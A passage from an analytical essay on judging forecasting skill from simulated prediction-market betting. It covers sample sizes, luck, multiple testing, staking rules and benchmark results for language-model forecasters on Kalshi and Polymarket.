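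The largest of these studies is Joshua Della Vedova's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets? Execution, not Information* (2026), which covers 222 million trades according to FatherSon's *Who Actually Profits from Prediction Markets?*. LeCompte explains in *Prediction Versus Execution* that Della Vedova divides each trader's return into two parts, one for picking the winning outcome and one for the price paid. Retail traders picked the winner more than half the time but lost money overall, while automated traders were right only about half the time and made hundreds of millions of dollars in profit. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* reports that skill at picking winners was almost unrelated to skill at getting a good price, and that the more accurate traders mostly bought after the price already reflected the news.

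The finding is a strong reason not to judge forecasters by how often they win. Someone who buys contracts at 90 cents that win 88% of the time is usually right but loses an average of 2 cents on each. The finding doesn't show that forecasting skill is useless, because win rate measures that skill poorly. In Della Vedova's division, much of the value of a forecast that improves on the price would be counted as a good purchase price. Quantpedia counts early positioning as part of execution, but a trader who buys early because they expect the price to rise is using a forecast.

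Together these studies suggest that the usual simulated bettor, who buys immediately at the best offer, trades in a way that tends to lose money. The same forecasts might produce better returns with limit orders, although no simulation can reliably estimate how many of those orders would be filled.

### Should costs count in a forecasting score?

One reason to include spreads, fees and limited depth is that a reported profit implies someone could have earned it, which is false if the simulated purchases use a midpoint price at which nobody was selling. Including costs also filters out trivial disagreements with the market, such as a forecast of 0.41 when Yes is quoted at 38 to 42 cents.

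However, costs depend on many things unrelated to the forecast. When Polymarket cut its weather fee in November 2026, the simulated return on weather forecasts improved without any change in the forecasts. Costs can also hide skill. Traders have no reason to correct a 1-cent error if doing so costs 2 cents, so small errors can persist in the price, and a forecaster who finds them is better than the market but can't make money from it. *Prediction markets and the need for “dumb money” as well as “smart money”* (2024), a post on Columbia's statistical modelling blog, argues that well-informed traders need enough badly informed ones on the other side to cover the exchange's cut. Without them, even a perfect forecaster may be unable to make a profit.

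The second argument is the better one for comparing forecasters. The score gap involves no trades, so it has no trading costs, and it credits forecasters for finding errors too small to exploit. It does require a reference price, and the midpoint of a current, reasonably narrow spread is a fair choice. But a benchmark that reports results in dollars should use asking prices, let the bettor hold cash, and show fees separately so that readers can update them when the exchange changes its rates.

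## How many bets it takes to tell skill from luck

Even with realistic prices and fees, a simulated return depends on which events occurred. Over hundreds of bets, a forecaster with no skill can still make money and a skilled one can lose money. The number of bets needed to tell them apart depends mainly on contract prices and the size of the skilled forecaster's advantage.

### The noise in a $1 bet

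Suppose Yes costs q and the price is fair, so the event really has probability q. A $1 stake pays 1/q with probability q and nothing otherwise, which averages $1. The average squared payout is q × (1/q)² = 1/q. Subtracting the square of the mean gives the variance,

1/q − 1 = (1 − q)/q,

and the standard deviation is its square root.

| Price | Standard deviation, $1 stake | Standard deviation, one contract | Bets needed to establish a 2% return |
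|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | $4.36 | 22 cents | 190,000 |
| 50 cents | $1.00 | 50 cents | 10,000 |
| 95 cents | $0.23 | 22 cents | 530 |

The last column requires an average profit two standard errors above zero. The standard error is the typical distance between an average and its long-run value. For n independent bets, it is the standard deviation of one bet's profit divided by √n. A bettor with no advantage finishes more than two standard errors ahead about 2.3% of the time, and more than three ahead about 0.13% of the time.

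When a simulation stakes the same amount on every bet, a few longshots can account for most of the variance in its average return. For example, if it stakes $1 in each of 90 markets priced at 50 cents and ten priced at 5 cents, the ten longshots account for 68% of the variance. If it buys one contract per market instead, they account for 2%.

### Establishing a 3-cent edge

If contracts cost 50 cents and pay $1 when they win, a bettor who wins 53% of the time makes an average profit of 6 cents per dollar bet. After n one-dollar bets, the standard error of that average is about 1/√n dollars, so 6 cents equals two standard errors when n = (2/0.06)², or about 1,100 bets. Reaching three standard errors takes 2,500 bets.

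With exactly that many bets, though, the forecaster has only an even chance of passing the test, because the observed profit is as likely to fall below 6 cents as above it. For an 80% chance of passing, the numbers rise to about 2,200 and 4,100. Trading costs increase the required number of bets much more. Kalshi's standard fee of 1.75 cents leaves 1.25 cents of the edge, and detecting that at two standard errors takes about 6,400 bets instead of 1,100.

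An accuracy score needs more data than a profit without costs. Suppose the forecaster correctly says 0.53 in every one of these markets:

| Measure | Average per market | Standard deviation | Markets for two standard errors | For three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit on one contract | 0.03 | 0.50 | 1,100 | 2,500 |
| Profit on a Brier-sized bet | 0.0018 | 0.03 | 1,100 | 2,500 |
| Brier score gap | 0.0009 | 0.03 | 4,400 | 10,000 |
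| Log-score gap | 0.0018 | 0.06 | 4,400 | 10,000 |

The decomposition from Gu and colleagues explains the factor of four. The profit on a Brier-sized bet equals the score gap plus (p − q)², which doesn't depend on the outcome. Luck therefore affects both measures equally, but the average profit is twice the average gap, which cuts the number of bets needed to a quarter.

Profit and the Brier score test different claims, so profit isn't simply a more efficient measure of the same thing. A profit shows that the true probability is above the price of 0.50, while a better Brier score requires it to be above 0.515, the midpoint between price and forecast. *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) sets out the general case. It takes more evidence to show that 53% is above 51.5% than that it is above 50%.

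The difference grows when the forecaster makes bold but flawed forecasts. *Foresight Arena* gives sample sizes for forecasts that differ from the price by 15 percentage points, in markets near 50%. Detecting a Brier score gap of 0.005 with 80% power, in a one-sided test at the 5% level, takes 5,567 predictions. Brier-sized bets on the same forecasts would earn 2.75 cents each on average, and about 180 bets would be enough to detect the profit. A benchmark can therefore show that a model's forecasts contain information missing from the price long before it can show that they are more accurate than the price.

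Varying the stakes can also reduce the number of markets needed. If half the market prices are off by 1 cent and half by 5 cents, and the forecaster is right about both, one-contract bets still need about 1,100 markets for the average profit to reach two standard errors above zero. Brier-sized bets need about 770, because they put more money where the edge is larger. If the forecaster's large disagreements with the market are mostly mistakes, the same sizing makes the true edge harder to detect or causes an overall loss.

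### The Toronto bet

The University of Chicago, whose researchers run Prophet Arena, gives an example of a model finding an edge. OpenAI's o3-mini gave Toronto Football Club a 30% chance of winning when the market price was 11 cents. Toronto won, and the bet returned about nine times the stake.

In a simulation with 100 markets, that payout of $9.09 adds 9 cents to the average return per dollar. If the other 99 bets return an average of 95 cents, the overall average is $1.03 if Toronto wins and 94 cents if it loses, so one football match decides whether the model appears to make money. With 1,000 markets, the same match moves the average by about 0.9 cents. Buying one contract instead of a dollar's worth also limits the effect, because the model then gains 89 cents on Toronto instead of $8.09.

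The win is weak evidence that 30% was a better estimate than 11%. If the market was right, about one in nine such bets would still win, so a benchmark with many models and thousands of markets will include many such wins. It is more useful to compare this bet with all the others in which o3-mini gave an 11-cent contract a 30% chance.

### How often random bets make money

Researchers can measure luck by placing bets at random. Wunderlich did this with real odds from women's tennis and found that a 10% return over 100 bets, or 15% over 50, could still be luck at the usual 5% level. This roughly fits the formula, which gives a standard error of 10% over 100 even-money bets. If the bookmaker's margin costs random bettors 5% on average, one in 20 of them will still make more than about 11%. Wunderlich recommends reporting any betting return with the probability that random bets would have matched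 it.

Returns from betting on horse races are much noisier. Browne, Rockloff and colleagues (2015), in *Delusions of Expertise*, simulated equal bets on randomly selected horses in 211 Australian weekend races. After adjusting for the house advantage, they concluded that a gambler would need net returns above 9% over more than 10,000 bets to count as an expert. A 9% return on 10,000 even-money bets would be nine standard errors above zero, but a horse picked at random is usually a longshot, so returns vary far more.

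That threshold would be too strict for someone who bets only on favourites, because a random bettor is a fair comparison only if they bet at similar prices. For a prediction market, a better method is to keep the forecaster's actual bets and stakes, draw new outcomes using the market prices as probabilities, and recalculate the profit thousands of times. The share of simulated profits that match or exceed the real one estimates the chance of doing at least this well if the prices were right. Related markets need their outcomes drawn jointly, which is harder because prices alone don't show how strongly the markets are related.

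### When many strategies compete

A threshold of two standard errors suits a single strategy chosen in advance. If a researcher tests 20 independent strategies with no edge, there is a 37% chance that at least one finishes more than two standard errors ahead. With 100 strategies, the chance is 90%. A threshold of three standard errors reduces these chances to 3% and 13%.

*Efficient Spread Betting Markets* (Vandenbruaene, De Ceuster and Annaert, 2022) argues for a threshold of three standard errors, based on four decades of research on American sports betting. It reviews 628 versions of simple strategies, such as betting on home underdogs, and finds that none of the studies corrected for the number of strategies tried. Many reported profits disappeared in later data, and the most profitable strategies tended to have the smallest samples. At the higher threshold, none of the 628 was significantly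 profitable after costs.

A threshold of three standard errors is a compromise. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error rate by the number of tests, would require 3.95 standard errors for 628 tests, and 4.11 if researchers had run twice as many and published half. Holm's method is slightly more lenient because it applies the full correction only to the strongest result, then relaxes it for each weaker one until a result fails. Both methods can be too strict when strategies overlap, such as when several language models buy mostly the same contracts. But a benchmark can easily involve many tests. Yang and colleagues evaluated 23 models, and trying four staking rules on each would give 92 returns to pick the best from.

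Skill is also hard to tell from luck in real betting accounts. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) examined profits from betting on when events would happen, using 13,241 Polymarket accounts that had traded in at least five series of related markets. About 1,030 of them (7.8%) had profits that were significant at the 5% level, but luck alone would have produced about 660. The paper estimates that only 1.4% to 3.8% of the accounts had skill at timing.

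Its best evidence for skill comes from checking whether results persisted in a second period. Of the accounts selected for their results in the earlier half of the data, 22.5% had significant results again in the later half, compared with 9.0% of the others. A test on new data needs no correction for the strategies tried earlier, as long as the researcher doesn't use that data to choose again. It can also overturn an earlier result. After *Not feeling the buzz* corrected the published tennis study, one strategy using a single bookmaker's odds remained significantly profitable, but it made no further profit over roughly three more years of matches.

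### Bets that win and lose together

The calculations so far assume independent bets. Prophet Arena's 72,136 markets belong to only 1,367 events, an average of 53 per event, and the outcomes of markets within an event are often correlated. If a city's temperature reaches 80 degrees, the contracts for "above 70", "above 72" and "above 74" all win.

When the m bets in an event have an average correlation of r, the variance of the overall average grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With 53 bets in every event and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 3.6, so 72,136 markets carry as much information as about 20,000 independent ones. With perfect correlation, they carry as much information as 1,367 independent markets.

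Some related bets cancel out instead. Suppose 30 teams each have a 1-in-30 chance of winning a championship, and a forecaster buys one No contract on each at a fair price. Exactly one contract loses, whichever team wins, so the total profit is always zero. Treating the bets as independent would give a standard deviation of 98 cents, when the correct figure is zero.

Resampling by event handles both cases. The researcher draws 1,367 events at random, allowing repeats, includes every market in each one, and recalculates the average return. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages forms the confidence interval. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) applies the same principle to Polymarket accounts. Its skill test randomises the direction of an account's trades one event at a time, because someone who buys "Trump wins" and sells "Harris wins" has effectively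 made one bet.

Repeated bets on the same market aren't independent, because one result settles them all. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that a trader who believed FiveThirtyEight's forecasts would have earned 32 cents per dollar on control of the US House. Those bets were all on a single contract, over 21 days of trading. Resampling the days would give a confidence interval, but every resample would contain the same election result, so the interval couldn't show how the forecasts would do in another election.

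Grouping by event doesn't remove every connection between bets. The same national polling error can affect dozens of separate races, so the researcher may have to group them by election night. Resampling also can't produce outcomes missing from the data. If the simulated bets are fifty fairly priced 5-cent contracts, each on a separate event, there is an 8% chance that none of them wins. Every resample then shows a total loss, and the interval has zero width, although the true average return is zero.

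### Comparing two forecasters on the same markets

Models in a benchmark often buy the same contracts, so they share much of their luck. A paired comparison removes the shared part by subtracting one model's return from the other's in each market. Suppose two models each stake $1 in 1,000 independent markets at 50 cents and choose the same side in 900. If their returns are treated as unrelated, the difference has a standard error of 4.5 cents per dollar. With pairing, only the 100 disagreements contribute, and the standard error falls to 2 cents. A 5-cent lead is then 2.5 standard errors instead of 1.1, even though the confidence intervals for the two separate returns overlap.

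Pairing helps accuracy scores even more. If the price is 80 cents and a model correctly forecasts a probability of 0.83, scoring the market and the model on different random questions takes about 220 times as many questions as scoring both on the same ones. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares language models this way, calculating each pair's Brier difference only on questions that both models answered.

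A paired comparison still includes the luck in the markets where the models disagree. In the example, the 5-cent lead comes from 100 markets, and a single longshot among them could reverse it. If two models bet on opposite sides in more than half of the markets, pairing their returns makes the standard error larger. This increase is correct, because luck that helps one model in those markets hurts the other.

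### Trimming and the Sharpe ratio

Trimming, or leaving out the most extreme results, limits the effect of longshots, but it can make fair bets appear to lose or make money. Of 100 one-dollar bets at a fair price of 5 cents, about five win and pay $20 each. Removing one win lowers the average payout from $1 to about 81 cents, and removing one loss as well barely raises it, because a loss is only $1. With 95-cent contracts, leaving out the worst 5% of results usually removes most of the losses, so fair bets appear to make a profit of up to 5%.

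It is reasonable to remove a bet if its data are wrong. The tennis study that *Not feeling the buzz* corrected included a bet on Polona Hercog at recorded odds of 5.50, when the best odds elsewhere were 2.10. The recorded odds made the bet look like a huge bargain, so the staking rule put 39% of its budget on Hercog, who won. That one bet turned a model's 7.4% loss into a 17.3% profit. If the odds are correct, a researcher can report the return with and without the largest win, but excluding that win only tests how fragile the result is and doesn't give a better estimate of the return.

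For independent bets, multiplying the Sharpe ratio (average profit over standard deviation) by √n gives the number of standard errors above zero. In the example of the 3-cent edge, the ratio is 0.06 per bet. Yang and colleagues offer it as a more stable comparison than Average Return, but every model they highlight loses money on average, and for losing bettors the ratio rewards noise:

| | Average profit per dollar | Standard deviation | Sharpe ratio |
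|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −10 cents | $1 | −0.10 |
| Model B | −10 cents | $4 | −0.025 |
| Model C | −20 cents | $4 | −0.05 |

Model B ranks above Model A only because its results are more volatile. Model C loses twice as much as A but also ranks above it, because its results are four times as volatile. Betting on more longshots can therefore improve a losing model's ratio even if its forecasts are no better.

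The ratio can also mislead when losses are rare. A bettor who buys twenty independent 95-cent contracts at fair prices has a 36% chance of winning all of them. The profits then don't vary, so the ratio is infinite even though the bettor has no edge.

### Wealth as evidence against the market

Some statisticians use betting as the test itself. Shafer (2019), in *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication*, proposes replacing p-values with the results of bets. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the hypothesis is true.)

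Suppose someone claims that a market's prices are the correct probabilities. A sceptic starts with $1, bets at those prices, and never risks more than they have. If the claim is true, every bet is fair, so the sceptic's expected wealth stays at $1 under any strategy. The chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most one in 20, because a higher chance would push expected wealth above $1. Reaching $20 is therefore evidence against the prices. Shafer suggests that multiplying the money by 5 might merit attention and that a factor of 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive.

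If the sceptic uses the Kelly split, each bet multiplies wealth by the likelihood ratio, which is the outcome's probability under the forecast divided by its probability under the price. For Toronto, this is 0.30/0.11 = 2.7, below Shafer's 5. If the 30% forecast was right, similar bets would typically take about 23 matches to turn $1 into $20.

A forecaster who correctly says 53% when the price is 50 cents typically needs about 1,660 bets to turn $1 into $20. After 100 bets, the same forecaster would typically have about $1.20. Shafer calls this typical amount the implied target and recommends calculating it before a study begins. An implied target of $1.20 means the study is too small to show much, even if the forecaster is right.

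Prophet Arena's Average Return is also a betting score when the prices are fair, but it is a weak one because it describes a bettor who divides the money equally among all the markets and never reinvests a win. Without compounding, small pieces of evidence don't accumulate in the score. A 6% return on 10,000 independent even-money bets is six standard errors above zero, but it only turns $1 into $1.06.

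A betting score of 20 is harder to reach than a p-value of 5%, because the sceptic has to bet before seeing the result, whereas a p-value measures how surprising the result was once it is known. Vovk (2020), in *Comment on Glenn Shafer's "Testing by betting"*, uses a rule of thumb that equates a 5% p-value with a score of about 3.2 and a 1% p-value with a score of 10.

Henzi and Ziegel adapt the method to test whether one forecast is more accurate than another. For the Brier score, the sceptic bets at the midpoint between the two forecasts instead of at the market price. With a price of 0.50 and a correct forecast of 0.53, the sceptic in effect buys Yes at 51.5 cents and typically needs about 6,600 bets to reach $20. Here too, there is a factor of four between beating the price and being more accurate than it.

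The main advantage of their betting test is that an evaluator can check the results at any time and stop when the evidence is strong enough. In one of their simulations, a standard test at the 5% level compared two equally accurate forecasts over 600 observations. An evaluator who also checked after 150, 300 and 450 observations, and stopped at the first significant result, would have declared a winner 12% of the time. People check live leaderboards far more often. The betting test keeps its error rate however often they check, but it is less likely to detect a real difference than a standard test with a fixed sample size. On rain forecasts for four European airports, the two tests mostly agreed.

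In the betting test, the sceptic must set each stake before seeing the outcome, and can multiply wealth from bet to bet only if each bet settles before the next begins. When forecasts overlap in time, Henzi and Ziegel split them into separate sequences and average the results, which weakens the test. An evaluator who tries many models must also count the money staked on all of them. If an evaluator starts with $1 on each of 20 models, and one reaches $20 while the others lose everything, the evaluator has only broken even.

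Henzi and Ziegel's null hypothesis is that the market is at least as accurate as the other forecaster in every case, so rejecting it with a high score shows that the other forecaster was better in some cases, but not necessarily on average. A high score also doesn't show that the forecaster knew anything about particular events, because a bettor can get one by exploiting a favourite-longshot bias in the market's odds.

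A low score isn't evidence that the market is right, because the stakes may have been too large. Uhrín and colleagues' bettor was ruined using full Kelly stakes on football, but the same forecasts typically brought a tenfold gain under fractional Kelly, with the fraction chosen on separate data. By Vovk's rule of thumb, that gain is as strong as a p-value of 1%, without correcting for the other staking strategies they tried.

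## What tests on AI forecasters found

Researchers have tried most of these staking rules on language models' forecasts, and the results seem to disagree. In Prophet Arena's 2025 data, every model's simulated bets lost money overall. In a July 2026 test, five newer models had simulated returns above 25%, but that test also used different stakes and a different set of markets.

### Prophet Arena in 2025

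Yang and colleagues scored 23 models, counting different reasoning settings as separate models, on 1,367 events that resolved before October 11, 2025. About three quarters of the events concerned sports. Every model read the same prices and the same news, which GPT-4o had gathered, so the test measures reasoning from given material but not the ability to search. The simulation staked $1 in each of the events' 72,136 markets, held every contract to settlement and charged no exchange fees.

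The table shows eight of the 24 entries, with 95% intervals for the payout. Ranks run from 1 to 24 because the market price counts as an entry.

| | Brier score | Brier rank | Payout per dollar | Return rank | Sharpe rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (High) | 0.184 | 1 | 0.943 ± 0.042 | 6 | 11 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 3 | 0.899 ± 0.043 | 10 | 18 |
| o3 | 0.188 | 5 | 0.959 ± 0.109 | 5 | 1 |
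| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.193 | 9 | 0.876 ± 0.050 | 17 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.193 | 10 | 0.982 ± 0.093 | 1 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.198 | 16 | 0.970 ± 0.104 | 2 | 8 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.219 | 20 | 0.805 ± 0.040 | 24 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.303 | 24 | 0.884 ± 0.058 | 14 | 19 |

Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to breaking even, at 98.2 cents, although it ranked tenth on the Brier score. DeepSeek-R1 ranked fourteenth on return but last on the Brier score, where it would have done better by answering 50% to every question. Across the 23 models, the rank correlation between the two measures is 0.15, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. With so few models, a correlation below about 0.4 is compatible with no relation.

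The intervals overlap too much to rank most of the models by return. Only Llama-4-Scout's interval lies entirely below Claude Opus 4.1's, though a paired comparison might separate more of the models. Seven models have intervals that include $1, so the data don't rule out their breaking even in the long run. These seven also have the widest intervals, and they include the five models with the highest returns. A few winning bets on longshots would produce this pattern, because each win raises a model's average return and widens its interval.

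Yang and colleagues write that the leading models consistently beat the market price on return, but only nine of the 23 models did. The comparison is also less useful than it looks, because a forecast equal to the price gives the same ratio of probability to price on both sides, so the betting rule has to break a tie in every market. The paper's main text breaks ties in favour of Yes, and an appendix in favour of No. Either way, apart from rounding, 89.9 cents is the payout from always buying the same side. A trader without skill would buy Yes in some markets and No in others, and might get a higher or lower payout.

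Ranking by Sharpe ratio changes the order again, with Claude Opus 4.1 falling from first to fourteenth and Gemini 2.5 Pro rising from seventeenth to third. Volatility doesn't fully explain these changes. Dividing Claude Opus 4.1's average loss of 1.8 cents by its ratio of −0.0763 implies a standard deviation of 24 cents per dollar, about the same as from buying only 95-cent contracts. That is too low for a model with one of the widest intervals in the table. The paper calculates the ratio over events and Average Return over markets, so the two rankings probably differ in how they weight the bets as well as in how they treat risk.

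### Newer models and other stakes

Gu and colleagues, three of whom also worked on Prophet Arena, produced a more recent ranking. They used 94,453 forecasts on Kalshi and Polymarket events by 18 models (counting different prompts separately). Each model covered at least 600 resolved events, though not all the same ones. They simulated buying at the quoted prices, so the returns account for the bid-ask spread, but they assumed unlimited market depth and, apparently from their description, no fees.

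The table gives the average gap in Brier score, the return on money staked with Brier-sized proper bets (with its 95% interval), and the return from betting the same amount in every market. The last column is the return from Brier-sized bets minus the difference the paper reports between the two betting rules. Letters mark different prompts.

| Model | Score gap | Return, Brier-sized bets | Return, equal bets |
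|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +0.0076 | +38.9% (27.4 to 50.9) | +8.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | +0.0039 | +29.0% (16.7 to 42.7) | +2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (A) | +0.0039 | +27.9% (21.1 to 34.3) | +2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.0033 | +26.7% (14.4 to 41.4) | +4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.0028 | +25.9% (13.4 to 38.9) | +5.8% |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −0.0059 | +16.8% (2.3 to 33.3) | +3.8% |
| GPT-5.5 (C) | −0.0056 | +7.3% (−3.3 to 17.3) | −1.5% |
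| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −0.0188 | +5.9% (−4.4 to 15.8) | +8.3% |
| Qwen 3.5+ (B) | −0.0342 | +5.6% (−2.1 to 13.3) | −2.7% |
| Kimi K3 | −0.0030 | +4.8% (−8.2 to 18.4) | +2.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.0203 | −0.2% (−7.8 to 7.3) | −2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 (D) | −0.0065 | −0.2% (−4.6 to 4.4) | +0.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | −0.0133 | −1.1% (−15.2 to 13.9) | +3.1% |
| GLM 5.2 | −0.0194 | −1.4% (−9.2 to 6.9) | +0.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (A) | −0.0292 | −5.1% (−11.5 to 1.4) | −3.9% |
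| Grok 4.5 | −0.0115 | −5.5% (−17.4 to 7.4) | −0.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (B) | −0.0236 | −5.8% (−19.0 to 8.5) | −4.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.0339 | −6.8% (−13.2 to −0.1) | −3.5% |

The first five models beat the market's Brier score by a margin that luck is unlikely to explain, and all five made money. This is a change from 2025, when the best model's score was within the margin of error of the market's.

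Accuracy and return also agree much better here. The rank correlation between score gap and return is about 0.8 with Brier-sized bets, partly because the score gap is one component of the profit. But it is still about 0.7 with equal bets, so a fixed stake alone doesn't make the two rankings very different. Two other differences probably matter more. Gu and colleagues size their bets in contracts, so a winning longshot affects the return much less than it does with a dollar bet in every market. And 18 of the 24 entries in the 2025 table had Brier scores within 0.02 of one another, so much of their order on return was due to luck.

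The order within the 2026 table is uncertain. GPT-5.5 returned 16.8%, 7.3% and −0.2% with its three prompts, a spread wider than the gap between most neighbouring models, though part of it may come from the different events each prompt covered. *ForecastGym* tested the related GPT-5.6 Terra with a dollar-based return and found an average loss of 5.7 cents per dollar at settlement, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol gained 26.7% in the 2026 table. The intervals for these two results overlap slightly, and the models, markets and stakes all differ.

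### Proper bets against the alternatives

Gu and colleagues conclude that, for the stronger models, only Brier-sized betting reliably makes money, but their figures support a weaker claim. The table shows the lowest and highest returns among the five models that beat the market's score. The returns in every row except the first again come from subtracting the reported differences.

| Stake | Lowest return | Highest return |
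|---|---|---|
| Brier-sized | +25.9% | +38.9% |
| Kelly-like weights on a fixed budget | +11.0% | +17.6% |
| Equal bet in every market | +2.0% | +8.6% |
| Larger bets on smaller disagreements | −4.6% | +0.2% |
| Only the largest disagreement in each event | −32.9% | +8.8% |
| Full Kelly, with compounding | −100% | +1,247% |

Brier-sized bets earned the most on a fixed budget, but Kelly-like weights and equal bets also made money for all five models. Kalshi's fee, which is 3.5% of the stake on a 50-cent contract, would turn two of the five equal-bet gains into losses, while the Brier-sized returns would stay above 20%.

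Betting only on the largest disagreement in each event did badly for four of the five models. In theory, this rule can lose money even for a more accurate forecaster, which could explain the result. A simpler possible explanation is that a model's largest disagreement within an event is often its largest mistake.

Compounding full Kelly stakes wiped out 17 of the 18 models, while GPT-5.6 Sol made more than 12 times its money. The paper attributes the losses to Kelly's sensitivity to forecast errors, but its formula may also be at fault. It gives the stake as |p − q|/(1 − q) of the bankroll for bets on both sides. That is correct for Yes, but the Kelly stake on No is (q − p)/q. If Yes costs 90 cents (q = 0.9) and a model's forecast is 0.5 (p = 0.5), the correct stake is 44% of the bankroll on No, but the printed formula gives 400%. The simulation borrows money when the stake exceeds the bankroll,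 but a correct Kelly stake at these prices never exceeds it. If the code follows the printed formula, the ruined bankrolls are poor evidence about Kelly betting. The Kelly-like weights have the same flaw, so a corrected version might perform differently.

### Profit from less accurate forecasts

Five models in the 2026 table made a simulated profit despite having worse Brier scores than the market, but only GPT-5.5 (B) has an interval for its return that is entirely above zero. Gu and colleagues split its 16.8% return into −15.4 percentage points from the gap between its Brier score and the market's, and +32.2 points from the size of its disagreements with the market. Qwen 3.5+ is the most extreme case, with −58.4 points from the score gap and +64.0 from disagreement.

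These two numbers also show how useful each forecast would be to someone who already knew the price. The best weight on the forecast, when blending it with the price, is the profit divided by twice the squared disagreement. That weight is 16.8/64.4, or about a quarter, for GPT-5.5 (B). It is about 4% for Qwen, so Qwen's forecasts added almost nothing, and its profit could easily be luck. The weight is 87% for Claude Fable 5 but 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro (B), even though the Gemini variant made the larger return, because Gemini's bigger disagreements with the price earned more but also contained more error. All these weights were fitted to past data, so the best weights for new forecasts would probably be lower.

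To study the effect of disagreement directly, Gu and colleagues built four synthetic forecasters. They took 27,516 real markets and moved each price by some amount, towards the actual outcome with a certain probability and away from it otherwise. They then adjusted that probability until all four forecasters had the same average score, first 0.05 better than the market and then 0.05 worse. These are the returns with Brier-sized bets:

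| Synthetic forecaster | Forecasts within 15 points of the price | Return when better than the market | Return when worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 85% | +48.8% | −76.8% |
| Brittle | 77% | +45.4% | −60.2% |
| Dispersed | 68% | +44.3% | −30.4% |
| Aggressive | 58% | +37.7% | −38.8% |

Brittle and Dispersed forecasters become less reliable as they move further from the price, but the other two don't. The profit decomposition explains most of the pattern. A forecaster who stays close to the price stakes less money, so the same score advantage or deficit produces a larger percentage return or loss. When the forecasters are worse than the market, large disagreements with the price also add more to the profit, which offsets some of the score deficit.

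The experiment shows that forecasters with equal scores can earn very different returns, but its forecasters are far from realistic. The gap of 0.05 is more than six times the best model's. To reach it with small disagreements, the Conservative forecaster has to pick the right side 99.9% of the time in the good case and only about 7% of the time in the bad case, where betting against it would be very profitable.

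The same study sorts 12 somewhat older models into these types. The seven Brittle models lost an average of 8.6%, while the three Dispersed models lost 7.2% despite much worse accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 again had the worst score but lost less than six of the seven Brittle models. The two Conservative models, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.6, matched the market's score almost exactly and returned 14.2% and 17.5%. Each figure uses whichever proper betting rule suited that model best on the same data, so all 12 returns are somewhat inflated.

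Some of the simulated profit also depends on prices that a trader might not have been able to get. In January 2026, a No contract on more than two inches of rain in Dallas cost 5 cents, and Gemini 3 gave No a 78% chance. The simulation bought 0.76 of a contract for 3.8 cents and received 76 cents, a return of 1,900%. Gemini had detected an inconsistency in the market's prices, which implied that more than three inches of rain was likelier than more than two. A price like that usually means few people are trading, so perhaps only a handful of contracts were for sale.

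### A month on Kalshi with $200

Gu and colleagues also tested their method with real money. For 26 days in April and May 2026, an agent built on Gemini 3 traded on Kalshi, starting with $200. Every two hours it updated its forecasts and moved its positions towards the Brier-sized bet. It considered only markets closing within 2 to 14 days, and avoided questions about what someone would say in public, because models had done badly on those before.

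The account ended at $360.67, a return of 80.33%. Without the three best and three worst trades, the return was 24.2%, so those six trades account for 56 of the 80 percentage points. The agent paid $26.31 in fees, or 13% of its starting money and about 14% of its profit before fees. It won 50.9% of the time. Kalshi has an interest in showing that good forecasters can make money on its exchange, and one of the paper's authors, Nicole Kagan, works at Kalshi Research.

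One profitable trade was on whether the president would sign any executive orders between April 19 and 25. Yes cost 66 cents. Gemini cut its forecast from about 77% to 31% because the president had signed a recent, widely reported order on April 18, a day too early to count. The agent bought 35 No contracts at 37 cents, sold some as their price rose, and held the rest until the market resolved No, for a net gain of $19.23.

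A second trade made even more. The agent bought 81 contracts on the level of the US petroleum reserve at 12 cents each, after Gemini worked out that the next official report would not include a large withdrawal. The price jumped to 87 cents the following day, and the agent sold for a gain of $60.75. The trade took place on March 30 and 31, before the stated trial period, so the reported result may not include it.

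Both trades relied on close reading of a rule or a date, which is a plausible strength of language models and hard to attribute to luck. The overall profit, made on $200 across 129 markets over 26 days, is weak evidence of how the agent would do the next month. It is no evidence of how the agent would do with $200,000, since it already failed to fill many of its orders. Gu and colleagues present the trial as a check that the method remains profitable after real spreads and fees, and the trial does support that.

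### Models that choose their own trades

In *Prediction Arena*, six models each received $10,000 of real money and decided for themselves what to buy, how much and when to sell. They traded on Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026, in a fixed list of 29 market series. The benchmark valued open positions at the price buyers were offering, so a model recorded a loss from the spread as soon as it bought. All six lost money:

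| Model | Return to February 14 | Return from then to March 9 | Full period |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −7.2% | −9.5% | −16.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | −4.4% | −16.3% | −20.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | −11.9% | −9.8% | −20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −7.2% | −20.2% | −25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3% | −7.0% | −30.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −26.8% | −5.4% | −30.8% |

The middle column is calculated from the other two, and the models' order in it is nearly the reverse of their order in the first. The two models that lost most in the first five weeks lost least in the next three, and the rank correlation between the periods is −0.8. With six models this could be chance, but there is no sign in the returns that some models had lasting skill that others lacked.

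*Prediction Arena* identifies the accuracy of a model's first purchase in each market as the main driver of success. That measure ignores the price paid, so a model can win more often than another and still lose more money. When the same models traded on Polymarket from February 9, Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of its settled positions and lost 1.85% of its money, while GLM-4.7 won 10.5% and lost 0.09%.

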